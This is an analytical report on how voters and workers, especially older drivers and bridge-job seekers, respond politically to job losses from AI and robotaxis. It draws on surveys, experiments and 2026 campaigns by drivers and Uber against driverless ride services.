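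In a 2014 poll of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 that Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent of those able to work gave the replacement of jobs by technology as a reason they were not working, compared with 32 percent who gave jobs moving overseas. Respondents could choose several reasons. In a 2017 Pew survey, 58 percent of American adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. But people who support such a limit in a survey may not care enough about it to change their vote.

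Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, examined how people judge a particular firm that automates. About 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a company introducing new technology. One group read only about lost jobs and pay, a second read in general terms about both gains and losses, and a third saw tables with specific changes in prices, jobs and wages.

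People who read about gains as well as losses thought the company's decision was fairer than people who read only about losses did. Lower prices mattered most, and people were much more likely to call the decision fair when the product became 20 to 50 percent cheaper. What people read hardly changed their views on government policy. All three groups liked retraining best and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least.

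This last result seems to conflict with Wu's, but a policy can gain support from people who feel threatened and still be unpopular overall. The two studies also covered different countries and asked different questions.

Experiments may understate the effect of real job losses, because reading a news article takes a few minutes and most of the participants had not lost a job to a machine. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a team including Anelli that made the threat more personal and had a larger effect. It showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their own occupation, which affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistributing income.

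Using AI can change people's politics without frightening them. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI felt no more at risk than before and liked the technology more, but became more supportive of progressive social policy.

### What people want governments to do about AI

Many voters want governments to act on AI, but few are willing to do much about it themselves. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among the roughly one-third who saw no political message before giving their views, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Few knew much about the technology. Fewer than a quarter chose the correct description of how language models work, and only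 about 12 percent gave a close estimate of the number of industrial robots in their country.

The other participants read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. The politician promised growth and new jobs in one version, warned of job losses and promised to protect workers in another, and combined the two messages in a third. The warning raised the share who wanted government action by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic message lowered it by 2.6.

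Battiston and colleagues also offered all participants a choice of real petitions on Change.org. About 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the petition that both supported AI and protected workers. Another 36 percent, or about 1 percent of all participants, chose the most critical option, which only protected workers.

The messages also brought people's views of AI closer together, because people who had started out hopeful reacted more to the warning and pessimists reacted more to the promise. Battiston and colleagues think this may be why parties have been slow to campaign on AI, since parties usually look for issues that divide voters clearly. That is a reasonable explanation for 2024, but members of Congress have since proposed taxes on AI companies to pay for jobs and retraining, so parties may be becoming less cautious.

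Voters also seem less likely to back a candidate over automation than over other threats to jobs. A 2024 study by Borwein and co-authors, cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that offshoring raised support for candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation and AI did not have the same effect.

### Older workers worry less about AI

The Federal Reserve surveyed 13,099 American adults about their finances in October 2025 (Burns, 2026, Reuters). The survey included questions about generative AI at work for the first time (Federal Reserve, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* fact sheet). Fourteen percent of workers aged 60 and over were concerned that they would lose their job to AI, compared with 24 percent of those aged 30 to 44 and 23 percent of those aged 18 to 29 (Moneywise, *Workers over 60 are the least worried AI will take their jobs*).

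People over 60 have fewer working years in which AI could replace them, so they have some reason to worry less. But a question about someone's present job doesn't measure their fear of losing a future one. A 61-year-old nurse who plans to leave the ward next year and drive for an app would probably say she isn't worried, because few people expect AI to replace her as a nurse. The survey also covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out those who have lost theirs and are looking for a bridge job.

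Losing a job could still matter to older workers even if their concern about it is low. More than half of the older workers the GAO interviewed for a 2026 report said they were not ready to retire or needed the income for everyday expenses. A 63-year-old told the agency that job security was a main focus because they were "one check from being homeless", Moneywise reports.

Fear of AI also varies by occupation, and some of the most worried people work in industries with many low-barrier jobs. The USC Schaeffer Center combined its 2026 survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents with answers many of them had given about AI the year before. Among people in film, television, gaming and other entertainment work, 59 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs like theirs than it created, compared with 36 percent of other workers. Entertainment workers put their own chance of losing a job to AI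 within five years at 30 percent, compared with 21 percent for other workers.

The only industry with a similar level of fear was administrative and waste management services. In American statistics, that category includes call centres, security firms, cleaning contractors and temporary staffing agencies, where many people find bridge jobs. A survey of this size includes few people from any one industry, so the result is only a rough indication.

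The published results on Waymo cover use and safety but not drivers' jobs. Only 9 percent of residents rated driverless cars safe from accidents, compared with 12 percent for Uber and Lyft, a difference that could be due to chance. Twenty-three percent rated driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for rides with a driver. Women accounted for almost all of this difference, with 21 percent rating driverless rides safe and 13 percent rating rides with a driver safe.

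Opponents of robotaxis may therefore persuade more people by talking about accidents than about drivers' pay. But any campaign to keep human drivers also has to respond to passengers who prefer to ride without a driver.

### Drivers against robotaxis

Robotaxis are a good test of whether losses lead to political pressure, because the machines are visible and drivers know whom to blame. Drivers and companies in several places have tried to restrict robotaxis.

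| Place, 2026 | Who acted | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | App Drivers Union and other labour groups | No legal permission for driverless ride services | Governor dropped the proposal |
| Atlanta | Ride-hailing drivers | Regulation of Waymo | Waymo still runs in the city |
| New Jersey | Uber | Human drivers on at least 85% of each operator's rides for three years | Still a proposal in September |
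| Washington, D.C. | Uber, unions and drivers, with different aims | Limits on driverless-only services, and protection for drivers | Committee rejected the bill that would have let robotaxis in |

In Atlanta, drivers met in Historic Fourth Ward Park on July 9 to protest against Waymo's expansion and circulated a petition for regulation. One of them, Bhupendra Chouhan, said his income had fallen by 40 percent since 2020, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). Waymo arrived only in June 2025, so it can't have caused the earlier part of that fall. The drivers complained that they were getting fewer rides and less money per mile. The report doesn't mention age.

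Drivers won more in Massachusetts, where they acted before robotaxis could take any of their trips. Governor Maura Healey had planned to include a provision in her economic development bill that would let companies such as Waymo carry passengers without a driver. The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers, objected, and its leaders and other labour groups met the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley. The governor's office then dropped the provision, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on *Boston Globe* reporting.

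Paley said only that the administration had listened to labour, employers and communities. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the *Globe* that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The Massachusetts and Atlanta cases suggest that whether drivers are organised matters more than how much work they have lost. Massachusetts drivers had the country's first union of app drivers, though they had lost no trips to robotaxis. Atlanta's drivers already had robotaxis on their streets but won nothing comparable.

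Drivers have also campaigned elsewhere. Drivers Union Oregon ran one in September 2026 under the slogan "Drivers Say Waymo Hell No".

Uber is a more surprising opponent, because for years it fought both taxi companies and unions. Steinhorn (2026), a former employee, recalls in *Uber's About-Face* that hatred of the taxi industry united almost everyone at the company when she joined in 2014. Uber now wants a "hybrid network" rule, which would require any company offering driverless rides to offer rides with human drivers too. Popa (2026) reported in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* that Uber has lobbied for such a rule in Washington and New Jersey. Waymo says the rule is unnecessary because its cars already share cities with human-driven services.

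Uber's lobbyists proposed the 85 percent requirement in New Jersey, according to Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. Under the requirement, a company that wanted to give 15,000 robotaxi rides a week there would also need to arrange at least 85,000 rides with human drivers. Uber already has the drivers, while Waymo would have to recruit them or work through a company like Uber.

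The rule would protect drivers, but that is probably not Uber's main reason for supporting it. Robotaxis provide less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips, and Uber earns nothing when passengers book a robotaxi through Waymo's own app. Uber has also put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies, so it does not object to the technology itself. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay the next stages of the rollout, but that the union isn't counting on Uber's support to last.

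The rejection of the Washington bill is also hard to read as a vote against automation, because the bill's supporters and opponents may both have disliked its terms. Robotaxi companies, unions and drivers all raised objections, and Uber wanted a rule that would hurt Waymo.

Drivers' jobs have also been an issue outside the United States. In 2023 India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would not allow driverless cars in the country because they would take drivers' jobs. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan, China, asked the city to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, which it blamed for its drivers' lost income. Neither argument singled out older drivers.

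### Why older drivers' losses carry little political weight

Older Americans vote at much higher rates than younger ones, which gives politicians a reason to pay close attention when older workers lose out, but several things weaken that link for bridge jobs.

Few voters are older drivers. If 16 percent of the 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts are 55 or over, as among Lyft's drivers, they number about 11,000. More than 3 million people vote in the state in a presidential election, so older drivers would make up less than half a percent of voters even if all of them voted. Some can't, because many drivers are immigrants and not all have become citizens. Older drivers could decide a very close race, but their union gives them more influence than their numbers do.

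The losses are concentrated in a few cities, while a national election is decided on many other issues. But local concentration can also help drivers, because city councils and state governments decide much of robotaxi policy, and a few thousand people can influence a council more easily than a presidential race. This is why the rallies and rules of 2026 were all local. Drivers in Boston only needed the governor not to permit robotaxis, while a driver in Phoenix, where they already run in large numbers, would need the state to take away a service that passengers use.

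Passengers vote too, and they far outnumber drivers. If robotaxi rides become much cheaper, as S&P Global expects, Magistro and colleagues' results suggest that many people will see the change as fair even if drivers lose work. Older passengers who can no longer drive may have the most to gain, so the age group that votes most includes both people who could benefit and drivers who could lose work.

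People who lose only a fallback have no reason to attend a rally. A 57-year-old clerk who would have driven for Uber after a layoff doesn't know he will need the job, and if he later finds that Uber isn't signing up drivers, he may never learn that robotaxis were the reason. Drivers who lose fares can organise because they already share an employer, in practice if not in law, and see the same cars on the street. People who might one day have become drivers don't form a similar group.

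Rules that help current drivers may or may not help those people. Massachusetts kept robotaxis out, which left driving open to newcomers who need it. An 85 percent rule would do much the same only if companies kept recruiting drivers. If they slowed recruiting, as Uber has in Atlanta and Austin, the rule would reserve the work for people already on the app, and a 60-year-old applicant would gain nothing from it.

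Office automation is likely to produce even less protest from older workers. A retired bookkeeper looking for part-time work gets no replies to applications and doesn't see the automation behind it. Such losses could still affect elections indirectly, as the European evidence suggests, if people who can't get by become dissatisfied with the government in general. Politicians might then see the anger without connecting it to AI.

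### Does compensation soften the backlash?

The best evidence that help for displaced workers changes votes comes from research on trade. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) used U.S. workplace records to compare changes in the president's vote share across areas that had lost different numbers of jobs to foreign competition. Voters punished the president's party more for those losses than for jobs lost for other reasons, especially when employers had moved the work abroad. Between 2000 and 2004, trade-related job losses reduced the president's vote share less in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

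Money may have eased the hardship, or workers may have felt that the government had noticed them. The result doesn't prove that the help changed votes, because the places that won more approvals may have had stronger unions or better-run state offices. Comparing workers who had lenient investigators with those who had strict ones, as Hyman did, could give a cleaner test. Because Margalit measured votes against the president, the result also doesn't show whether help made people more accepting of trade.

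If compensation works the same way for AI as it did for trade, it may matter less, because there would be less anger to soften. Voters reacted more strongly to losing jobs to foreign competition than to losing them for other reasons, and automation is usually one of those other reasons. Compensation for jobs lost to robotaxis would also have to reach contractors, whom nearly all existing schemes exclude.

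Colantone is hopeful that governments can pay for such help because firms that adopt robots are usually growing and successful. He argues that governments could tax part of the gains and spend it on the people and regions that lose, whereas competition from imports often left whole industrial districts in decline. Waymo isn't yet such a firm, since it still loses money. The drivers' fund in the revised Washington bill would have been too small to change how most drivers feel about robotaxis, and Waymo's proposed $20 million would amount to little per driver if it had to cover all the company's cities.

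Politicians also face a conflict between the help voters prefer and the help that works for older people. Retraining was the most popular response to automation in the four countries Magistro and colleagues surveyed, but it is rarely worthwhile for someone of 62. Their survey did not ask about wage insurance, which has stronger evidence behind it for people around 50. A government could therefore satisfy most voters with a retraining fund while doing little for the drivers and clerks nearest to retirement.
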